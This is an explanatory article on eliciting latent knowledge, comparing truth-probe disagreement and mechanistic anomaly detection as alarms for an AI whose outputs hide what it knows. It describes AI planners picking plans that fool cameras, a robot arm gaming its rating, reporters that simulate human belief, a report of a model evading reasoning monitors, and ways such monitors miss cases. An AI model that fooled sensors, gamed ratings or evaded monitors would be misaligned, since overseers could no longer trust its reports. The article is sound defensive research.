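# Disagreement among truth probes and mechanistic anomaly detection as ways to flag what an AI leaves unsaid

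## The problem of an AI that knows its sensors were fooled

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to reveal what it knows when its outputs do not show it. For example, a model might predict a security camera's images so well that it accounts internally for a thief fooling the camera, while the images it predicts look normal. People could try to extract the truth from such a model, or they could pursue the lesser goal of an alarm that flags inputs on which they should not trust appearances. Two candidate alarms are disagreement among truth probes, which compares several readings of the model's internal state, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that the model produced through an unusual internal process.

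Developers currently rely on a simpler check, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that this check works less well than it did on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, but the company concludes that auditors need other techniques as well.

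### The diamond vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owners can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to work all the actuators, so an AI operates them.

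The core of this AI is a predictor that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, and a second model is trained to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

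Some of these plans are simple enough for the owners to follow in full, but for many others they can judge only the video at the end. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal and a plan that lets a thief swap it for a convincing fake can produce the same video and so get the same rating. The planner could pick the bad plan without any ill will, because the rating doesn't penalize it.

An obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues favour this but do not want to depend on it, because extra sensors may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans. The owners would also be in the odd position of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

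Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge, so they use rough tests to judge whether the predictor "knows" about the theft. The most telling test is whether some feature of the model's computation closely tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. Suppose the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond by computing that a robber will leave a fake on the pedestal. The robbery is then part of the computation in a fairly plain sense, and the forecast would have been worse without that step. Other cases may be less clear, but the argument that follows only needs clear ones.

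### Why labels do not settle the matter

A neural network turns its input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Any information the predictor has about the thief must be in these numbers. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, trained on the activations to recover a particular fact. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this idea to look for truth itself inside language models, without human labels. The vault example has a more general component, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

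If one neuron represented "the diamond is in the room", anyone could read it off. The problem is harder when a familiar concept is a complicated function of the model's internals. For example, a predictor that tracks atoms may have no variable for diamonds, so someone has to find the right way to translate its information about atoms into a statement about the diamond.

The natural approach is to train the reporter. A weak AI first runs the vault for a while, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and people label what happened. Developers then train the reporter to match those labels and hope that it also answers truthfully in situations that people cannot judge. But two quite different reporters would pass this training.

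- The *direct translator* says what the predictor takes to be the case. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks whether it lies inside the vault, and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* says what a person would believe on seeing the sensor readings. It takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor, and then works out what conclusion a human viewer would draw.

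Human labels cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let T(x) be the direct translator's answer in situation x, and H(x) the human simulator's. The labels come from people, so they equal H(x). People label only the situations they are sure about, and if they and the predictor are both right there, H(x) = T(x) on every labelled example. Training adjusts a reporter only by its errors on those examples, so both reporters get the same score. They differ only where appearances would fool a person, and no reliable label exists there. When people mislabel an example, the label still equals H(x), so the mistake counts in favour of the human simulator.

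Christiano and colleagues try several ways of getting better labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tampers with it on purpose and then labels the result. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, as intended. But a reporter that imitates a more patient observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses, gets it right and is still a human simulator.

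The next step is to have AI assistants teach the labelers new science. This also raises the limit on what the labelers can understand, but a limit remains. An attack might exploit some fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous, and people may not understand that fact even with help. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that tunes a network's parameters, may pick up such knowledge with fewer resources than anyone would need to explain it. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human the available resources allow would then pass every test and miss this attack.

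This is a worst-case argument, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation where it fails, however unlikely. They do not claim that ordinary training would produce the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that it would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, but they have no reason to count on it.

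### Narrow elicitation

Narrow elicitation limits ELK to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is going on. The most important of these is whether things look fine for the reason people assume.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues replace the diamond with human beings. A powerful AI is in charge, and on camera everyone looks safe and content. The viewer assumes that the AI met people's needs, that they went on living normal lives, and that working sensors recorded them. But other histories would produce the same footage. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may point at a moving picture, at automata built to look human, or at actors. The people may be the original ones, with tiny computers now controlling some of their neurons. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the expected causal history from all of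 these.

The AI does not have to explain why its sensors show what they do. If somebody replaces a chair with an identical one, it is wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It would be fine for the AI to say that the chair looks the same by chance, or for reasons beyond human understanding, even if the AI's model contains a full explanation. People need to know that the usual explanation is false, but they don't need the true one, which might involve technology they have no concepts for.

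Narrow elicitation can also miss some kinds of interference. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number and he says "7" because a tiny machine in his brain nudged a neuron. Nobody had an explanation for the 7 beyond randomness, so the machine doesn't contradict any expected explanation, and narrow elicitation may not flag it. The case is different if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of Bob's brain produces "Paris", because people have an explanation of how Bob comes to say that, and the machine contradicts it. For the same reason, narrow elicitation can overlook subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that slowly changes what a person values without any step looking wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with manipulation by other means.

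They still think the narrow version has a good chance of being enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. That is a large hope about the future, but the case for starting with the narrow problem does not depend on it, since a method that cannot detect a replaced diamond is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

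### Settling for an alarm

If people only need to distinguish the expected history from everything else, they may not need a full reporter, and a single bit might be enough. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, reframes the problem as determining whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

Normally the image stays the same because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, that explanation no longer holds, even though no pixel changes. It would fail even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. The arrangement usually persists because small disturbances do not shift it, but here a huge disturbance left the arrangement unchanged because someone carefully recreated it. The Alignment Research Center suggests that one could define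 "not stealing the diamond" as any action that leaves it on camera for the normal reason.

This kind of alarm works as a veto. The planner looks for plans whose videos look good and rejects any plan that raises a flag. But a flag is not enough to determine whether the diamond is still there. The diamond may be gone, the camera may be showing a recording, or the AI may have stopped the thief with a legitimate method that nobody had seen before.

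The alarm also can't serve as a reward by itself. Suppose the thief walks out with the diamond in full view. The camera shows an empty pedestal for normal reasons, so the alarm stays silent. An AI trained only to avoid flags could therefore allow a disaster as long as the cameras recorded it accurately, so someone still has to rate what the footage shows. Christiano and colleagues also sketch a plan for building an AI's goals out of narrow elicitation, in which people compare possible futures by asking ordinary questions about them, such as whether they would get fed or miss a meal. An alarm can't provide the answers to these questions.

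The Alignment Research Center proposes responding to a flagged case by shutting the system down and retraining it on that case, but concedes that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe. In others, nobody can supervise the flagged case well enough to retrain the system on it.

Both alarms output a single bit, but they compute it differently. A disagreement flag uses several candidate truth features, which are internal features that have behaved like truth on every check so far but may not track what the model believes. It triggers when these features give conflicting answers on an input, as a direct translator and a human simulator would after a successful theft. An anomaly flag uses mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which compares the internal mechanism behind a model's behaviour on a new input with the mechanism at work on ordinary ones. It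 triggers when the mechanisms differ, even if the input looks ordinary.

Early versions of both methods appear in the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train a variety of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that goes wrong in a new situation has most likely done so by imitating people, who would have seen nothing amiss, so a report of tampering deserves attention even when most reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training has pushed any reporter toward frightening answers or toward disagreement for its own sake. They also suggest examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, an idea the Alignment Research Center later developed into mechanistic anomaly detection.

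### Trusted sets, misses and false alarms

Both methods need a trusted set, which is a collection of examples on which people are confident that nobody tampered with anything, or that the labels are right. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) formalizes this for anomaly detection. A defender receives a trained model, knows nothing about how its makers trained it, and has a set of samples on which the model is known to behave normally. Those samples define "normal". For the vault, the Alignment Research Center assumes a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay put and always really does.

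The choice of trusted set affects both misses (bad cases that raise no flag) and false alarms (harmless cases that raise one). If the set contains no attempted robberies, for example, a clever, honest defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering.

Most detectors produce a score, and people decide how high it must be to count as a flag. Suppose a detector scores seven plans, and a higher score means more suspicion. Three plans tamper with the camera and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Four are harmless and score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, there is one miss (the tampering plan at 0.4) and one false alarm (the harmless plan at 0.8). Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm but adds a second miss (the tampering plan at 0.7).

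To measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven plans give 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one bad and one good plan. The bad plan scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

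A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not account for how rare the bad cases are. If ten of 10,000 plans involve tampering, a detector that catches all ten and flags 1% of the harmless ones has an AUROC of at least 0.99. It also raises about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of the plans it flags involve tampering.

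## Flagging when candidate truth features conflict

Flagging disagreement requires candidate truth features to compare, and people have to find them without relying on labels that a human simulator would also match. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers, as a truth feature should.

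### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions and doesn't need their answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both texts, and CCS records the activations. These differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the difference due to the endings, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns what remains into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

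Let p⁺ be the probe's number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its number for the "No" text. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes low confidence. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

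The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both orientations and kept the better result. A disagreement flag also requires orienting the probes, because two otherwise identical probes would seem to conflict on almost every input if one were flipped. People could use the labels in a trusted set to orient all the candidates the same way.

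Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of the data. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe.

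Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models resisted this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have read what the model knows instead of what it outputs. However, the models behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may explain the fall. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively lie, and they note that CCS depends on the model evaluating whether its input is true.

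### From choosing a candidate to comparing them

A feature that passes this test may still track what a human would say. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, expected future models to contain such features and proposed a way to deal with them, which rests on four hypotheses:

1. An advanced language model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for example by running CCS once, then searching for another feature that has a low loss but is decorrelated with the first, and so on.
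3. One of these features is what the model itself believes.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature with a little more information, which they can get without human labels.

Burns usually imagined that the last step would need one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought that even needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

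One of Burns's tests for choosing between candidate features uses questions that people can't answer. A feature for what people would say should give about 0.5 on these, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. Another test applies when the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Burns suggests that such an AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so the points where the two candidates differ should be easier to predict from the representations behind the lying AI's answers than from those behind the honest answers.

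Burns wanted to choose one candidate and read the truth from it. An alarm uses the same list of candidates but doesn't need the fourth hypothesis, because people can notice that the candidates differ without knowing which one is the model's belief. But the alarm gives people no answer on the inputs that set it off.

### The rule and its guarantee

Suppose there are k candidates, and let pᵢ(x) be the probability that candidate i gives to some statement about input x. The rule is to flag x if the largest gap between any two candidates is greater than a threshold t:

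flag x if max pᵢ(x) − min pᵢ(x) > t

Now let b(x) be the probability that the model itself assigns to the statement. The rule comes with a simple guarantee.

- **Premise 1:** at least one candidate tracks the model's belief on x, so pᵢ(x) = b(x) for some i.
- **Premise 2:** the candidates agree on x, meaning that the largest gap is at most t.
- **Conclusion:** every candidate's answer is within t of b(x), so the agreed answer is what the model believes, up to that margin.

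For example, if t is 0.2 and the highest candidate gives 0.95, the model's own probability is at least 0.75. If the best candidate matches the model's belief only to within 0.05, that minimum drops to 0.70.

The guarantee needs only one candidate that tracks the model's belief. Even if nine others imitate people, that one will raise the flag when the model believes the diamond is gone and people would believe it is there. But the guarantee covers only what the model believes, which may be false, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

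People can check the second premise numerically if the candidates' probabilities are comparable. Probabilities from CCS probes are not very comparable. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) found that the probes' loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. The probes often assigned a very high probability of being true to both texts in a pair, or a very low one to both. Their final answers were still mostly right, but a gap between two such probes' probabilities could easily come from bad calibration.

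The first premise is much harder to check because it has to hold on the input people are worried about. A candidate might track the model's belief throughout the trusted set but stop during a theft, where no label would reveal the change.

For example, if one candidate assigns 0.95 to the statement "the diamond is on the pedestal" and the other assigns 0.10, the gap is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule flags the input.

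The case is harder when the footage would leave people unsure, so the human-belief candidate gives 0.5 while the other gives 0.97. The gap of 0.47 falls just short of the threshold but would exceed one of 0.4. In one sense there is no conflict, since "don't know" doesn't contradict "yes". Burns would welcome this pattern because it helps to show which candidate is which. An alarm that counted it as a conflict would go off whenever the model had information that people lacked, which could be very often for an advanced model.

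If the second candidate gives 0.03 instead of 0.97, the gap is still 0.47, but the model now believes that the diamond is gone. For a safety question, it therefore seems better to also require, before accepting a plan, that every candidate give at least, say, 0.9 to the statement that the diamond is safe. This rejects both plans, including the harmless one, but people who can't tell what they are looking at had little reason to approve that one anyway. The extra condition also rejects a plan if all the candidates give 0.5, since they then agree perfectly but don't indicate whether the diamond is safe.

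### Too many candidates

Burns's first hypothesis was that there are only a few truth-like features. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disagree in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They first prove that the CCS loss does very little to narrow down the candidate features.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, by reporting any yes-no property of questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose h is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. If h is 1, the first term of the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the second is [min(1, 0)]² = 0. Both terms are also zero if h is 0. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers, and each pattern has a probe with zero loss.

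A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any desired pattern of yes-no answers, one can build a new probe that keeps the original probabilities where the answers already fit the pattern and replaces each p with 1 − p elsewhere. The new probe gives exactly the desired answers and has the same loss as the original when the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike.

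These theorems prove that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may not be able to express them and that training may not find them. They therefore ran experiments to see what training does find. They mostly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and compared CCS with two simpler methods that look for the most prominent split in the activations.

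In the first experiment, the model read film reviews and the probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Every unsupervised method dropped to chance accuracy (50%) on the reviews. The two simpler methods had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

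In the second, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes learned to report her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than a feature for Alice's beliefs.

The third experiment is the most relevant to an alarm. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. When the model read a new text about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although these probes did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly kept their accuracy, though their activations also showed signs of the split.

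A trusted set would easily rule out the "Banana" feature, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the labels on twenty reviews. It would rule out the feature that tracks the opinions of company-hating Alice only if it included examples about companies, because she is right about everything else, just as a human simulator is right wherever people can check.

Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have many features like this, since representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Burns had considered this possibility, but thought a model would gain little from working out whether Bill Gates, for example, would believe a random statement, unless the prompt asked about him. The experiments don't settle this, because every prompt included Alice. But much ordinary text involves people with opinions, so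 the alarm would have to work on text that includes them.

The number of candidates could be far larger in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, because a human simulator can be modified in exponentially many ways to give different answers in unfamiliar situations. Thirty independent changes, each present or absent, give about a billion versions. All of them could match the labels, and training might be more likely to produce any one of them than the direct translator. Searching for unusual reporters doesn't help either, since most of them would be modified human simulators.

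The guarantee still holds, because one good candidate is enough, but its first premise is hard to satisfy without causing false alarms. A short list of candidates probably omits the direct translator, and a long one includes extra candidates that disagree on harmless inputs. If each extra candidate departs from the model's belief on 2% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, ten of them would cause false alarms on about 18% of harmless inputs, and a hundred would do so on about 87%.

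Candidates are also hard to count. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. He found 20 such probes, with accuracy declining only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for instance, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Combinations of good probes were often good too, so he concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, far more than Burns had hoped.

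Burns replied that the 20 probes might all sort statements into true and false in roughly the same way. For example, if every true statement sits at the point (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, ..., −1), each coordinate classifies them perfectly by itself, and all of them give the same answers. Roger's own results offer some support for this. When he removed the single direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one, both CCS and probes trained on labels fell to chance.

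Disagreement can raise an alarm only if the candidates sometimes give different answers. Twenty copies of one feature would cause no false alarms, but if that feature represented what people believe, the copies would also agree throughout a theft and raise no alarm.

### Knowledge that never reaches a sentence

CCS works on sentences, but a model could encode knowledge that it never connects to a sentence. Burns's example is MuZero, a game-playing system with superhuman concepts that have no link to language. A language model might likewise never compute whether a given statement is true, because the answer might not help with its task. The candidate truth features could then all reflect what people would say, in which case they would agree on every input. The problem is worse in the vault example, where the predictor forecasts video and may never process a sentence.

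Burns replies that if an advanced model is prompted with a series of very hard questions and their correct answers, it should continue with more correct answers, if it knows them, because that is what a good predictor of text would do. To do this, the model has to detect that the text so far is true, so it should represent truth internally, much as models represent whether a text is positive or negative in tone. Burns adds that it should be easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer, and a probe only needs the model to consider it. He put the chance that future models will represent truth in this way, or that developers can easily make them do so, at about 75 to 80%.

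Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the vault report, accepted the first reply but was less convinced by the second. A model may represent the truth in some sense and still be hard to read. He cares about whether "report the truth" is simpler to extract than "use what you know to give the answer that minimizes the loss". If truth is a linear feature, honest answers are far simpler than almost any form of cheating, and probes trained with labels should find them as easily as CCS does. If truth is more complicated, training without labels doesn't solve the problem.

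Christiano still thought the chances were better than even that truth is simple enough, at least for some time after models pass human level. He worried most about models that no longer learn mostly from human text, because nothing would then tie their beliefs to human statements. He suggested testing the methods on Go-playing systems, which never learned from true sentences. He and Burns therefore disagree mostly about degree. Good CCS results on questions that people can already answer can't settle the disagreement, since a feature for human opinion would do just as well on those questions.

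### Building a varied set

Even if the model's belief can be found, people need a method that finds both it and the human-belief feature. Burns suggested searching for candidates that are decorrelated from each other. Roger's experiment shows that making their directions differ isn't enough, because candidates with different directions can still give the same answers.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) work directly on the answers. They developed their method, DivDis, for image and text classifiers whose training data leaves open what they should learn. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label all of these images correctly by using either the animal or the background, and only a picture such as a cow on sand would show which one it uses.

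DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, on two sets of data. The first is labelled, and every head has to get it right. The second is unlabelled and includes ambiguous cases such as cows in deserts. On this set, the method pushes the heads toward giving independent answers. In outline, the loss is:

total loss = errors on labelled data + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ × (imbalance in each head's answers)

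Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same answer.

Training the heads to disagree as much as possible can leave them using the same features. If one head classifies the unlabelled images by background, another can always give the opposite answer by using the background too, and then neither uses the animal. Training the heads to be independent avoids this, because two heads that always give opposite answers are as dependent as two that always agree.

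Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. So training several reporters in the usual way may not produce much variety.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' answers. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that does best on them. The disagreement rule uses nearly the same quantity for a different purpose. DivDis can use disagreement to choose a head because a person can look at a picture and see that it shows a cow. If a theft fools every camera, nobody can supply the label, so the disagreement can serve only as a warning.

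More heads are not always better for this. In one toy example, Lee and colleagues placed labelled points in two opposite quarters of a plane and left the other two quarters unlabelled. Twenty linear heads covered the full range of straight boundaries that fit the labels. Some of those boundaries put a given point in the unlabelled quarters in one class and some put it in the other, so a varied enough set of heads disagrees about every point there. An alarm built from these heads would flag everything unlike the labelled data, whether or not anything was wrong.

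Independence is also a problematic goal when tampering is rare. If the camera is fooled in 1% of the unlabelled situations, a human-belief head and a model-belief head should agree on about 99% of them. The loss would penalize that agreement, even though these are the two heads people want. The unlabelled set would need a larger share of cases where appearance and reality differ, and people would have to collect those cases without being able to recognize them.

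A diverse set can also leave out the head that people need. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examined DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT. The heads these methods found differed, but they still reflected the learning algorithm's bias towards some kinds of solution. If that bias favours human simulators, these methods could return several human simulators.

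The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal from a contest for new ideas on ELK. Many reporters are trained, each with access to a random part of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some parts are enough to translate directly but not to simulate a human. The counterexample is a predictor in which simulating a human takes far fewer activations than translating directly. Almost every part that allows direct translation then also allows human simulation, so training may never produce a direct translator.

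### Stress tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent broad test of these methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that earlier datasets were too easy, because truth was usually the most prominent feature, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested a range of methods on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

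The methods included CCS and a simpler probe that uses the most prominent direction of difference within contrast pairs. They also included an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues also combined 128 or 256 probes into ensembles, hoping that at least one probe would pick up the right concept even if the most prominent concept was wrong. This is close to the first premise of the disagreement rule.

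For the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues took school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and made a randomly chosen one stand out. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model.

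Canavan and colleagues then tested the methods on whether statements by politicians were factually correct. Most methods gave answers that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were the ensembles built from prominent directions, which is some evidence that a larger collection can contain a feature that a single probe misses. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) had proposed handling distracting features by sorting contrast pairs into groups and normalizing each group separately. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems with the professor's opinion, it made no appreciable difference.

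The second challenge matters for trusted sets because they may contain only cases where nothing went wrong. The task was to separate safe command sequences from malicious ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it trained on different data. On the maths problems, training only on correct solutions made CCS clearly worse, while training only on incorrect ones did no harm, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

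The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. The test measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths, which is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if the opinions all get middling scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. This is a problem for Burns's idea of recognizing the human-belief feature by its answers of 0.5, since existing probes don't reliably give such answers where they should.

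None of these experiments tests the disagreement rule. The ensembles merged their probes' scores into a single answer, so the other probes' scores could outweigh those of a single probe that tracked the truth, whereas the rule would have flagged the disagreement. The results do show how hard it is to find a good candidate. Canavan and colleagues also did not test models that deliberately interfere with the search, and they warn that when people have no labels for the real task, a method can fail without anyone noticing. With a disagreement flag, all the candidates could agree in such a failure.

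## Flagging when behaviour lacks its usual explanation

An anomaly flag requires an explanation of how the model normally comes to predict a safe-looking diamond, and a way to check whether that explanation covers a new input. Unlike a disagreement flag, it doesn't depend on having a candidate feature that tracks what the model believes. Paul Christiano proposed this approach in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

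### The definition

The definition starts with a function f that turns an input into a number. It combines an AI model with some property of the model's output. In the vault, an input x is a plan, and f(x) could be 1 if the predicted video shows the diamond in place and 0 if it doesn't. There is also a trusted set D, on which f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, MAD asks how much of the deviation

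f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain f's variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

Suppose the diamond stays in view in 90% of the trusted plans and visibly disappears in the other 10%, so E[f] = 0.9. A new plan that keeps the diamond in view has f(x*) = 1, a deviation of 0.1. If the usual explanation accounts for all of the 0.1, there is no anomaly. If it accounts for none of it, the model made a common prediction for an unusual reason, and the detector should flag the plan.

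One of Christiano's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. Two sensors each watch one cell, and in some trusted examples the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, always because a single glider passes both. On a new input, two separate gliders might hit the sensors 200 steps apart, producing the same readings even though the usual explanation is false.

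### The difference from outlier detection

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things that are unusual in themselves. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, gave the example of a factory that measures every widget and rejects any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This works without a definition of a bad widget, as long as most widgets are good and the bad ones have different measurements. The method would miss a successful theft, because everything people can measure looks normal.

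MAD applies the same idea to how the model handles an input. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model can behave normally on an outlier and abnormally on an innocuous example. Xu imagines a model that has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. The model still adds them with the same algorithm, so MAD should not flag them.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why the shortcut of looking for outliers among the model's activations, instead of its inputs, may not be enough. Simple outlier detection treats every direction in the activations as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The anomaly may also lie in a combination of activations that a linear method can't detect, such as the product of three of them.

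For example, suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always +1. Four combinations allow this: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If these are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. A detector that uses only averages and correlations would therefore not flag (1, 1, −1), even though its product is −1. It would miss this change even if the model's prediction depended on the product.

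Neyman proposes finding the features that explain why a model gets high ratings on the trusted set, then using only those features to predict its rating on a new input. He mentions a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The features that explain the ratings of real grasps should predict a low rating for this fake grasp. If the arm gets a high rating anyway, something other than those features must explain it.

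### What could count as an explanation

There are two ways to explain why a predictor shows a stable diamond. One is that developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay put. Christiano calls this a teleological explanation. It would be little help to an alarm, because a predictor that correctly forecasts tampered footage is also doing what it was trained to do. A mechanistic explanation shows, without referring to training, how these particular weights, applied to these inputs, produce such a specific pattern across millions of pixels and several camera angles.

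The mechanism will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic things that persist over time, while a complex one might simulate physics, so that persistence is a complicated consequence of how atoms behave. Christiano wanted an explanation weaker than a proof. He did not expect anyone to prove, from the weights of such a simulation, that diamonds tend to stay where they are. He acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, though he had two candidates.

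The first was the heuristic argument, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu described in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent until there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near n has roughly a 1/ln n chance of being prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)², which is large enough to expect infinitely many pairs. They then correct the estimate for known connections, such as the fact that n and n + 2 are both odd or both even. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians generally find this argument convincing.

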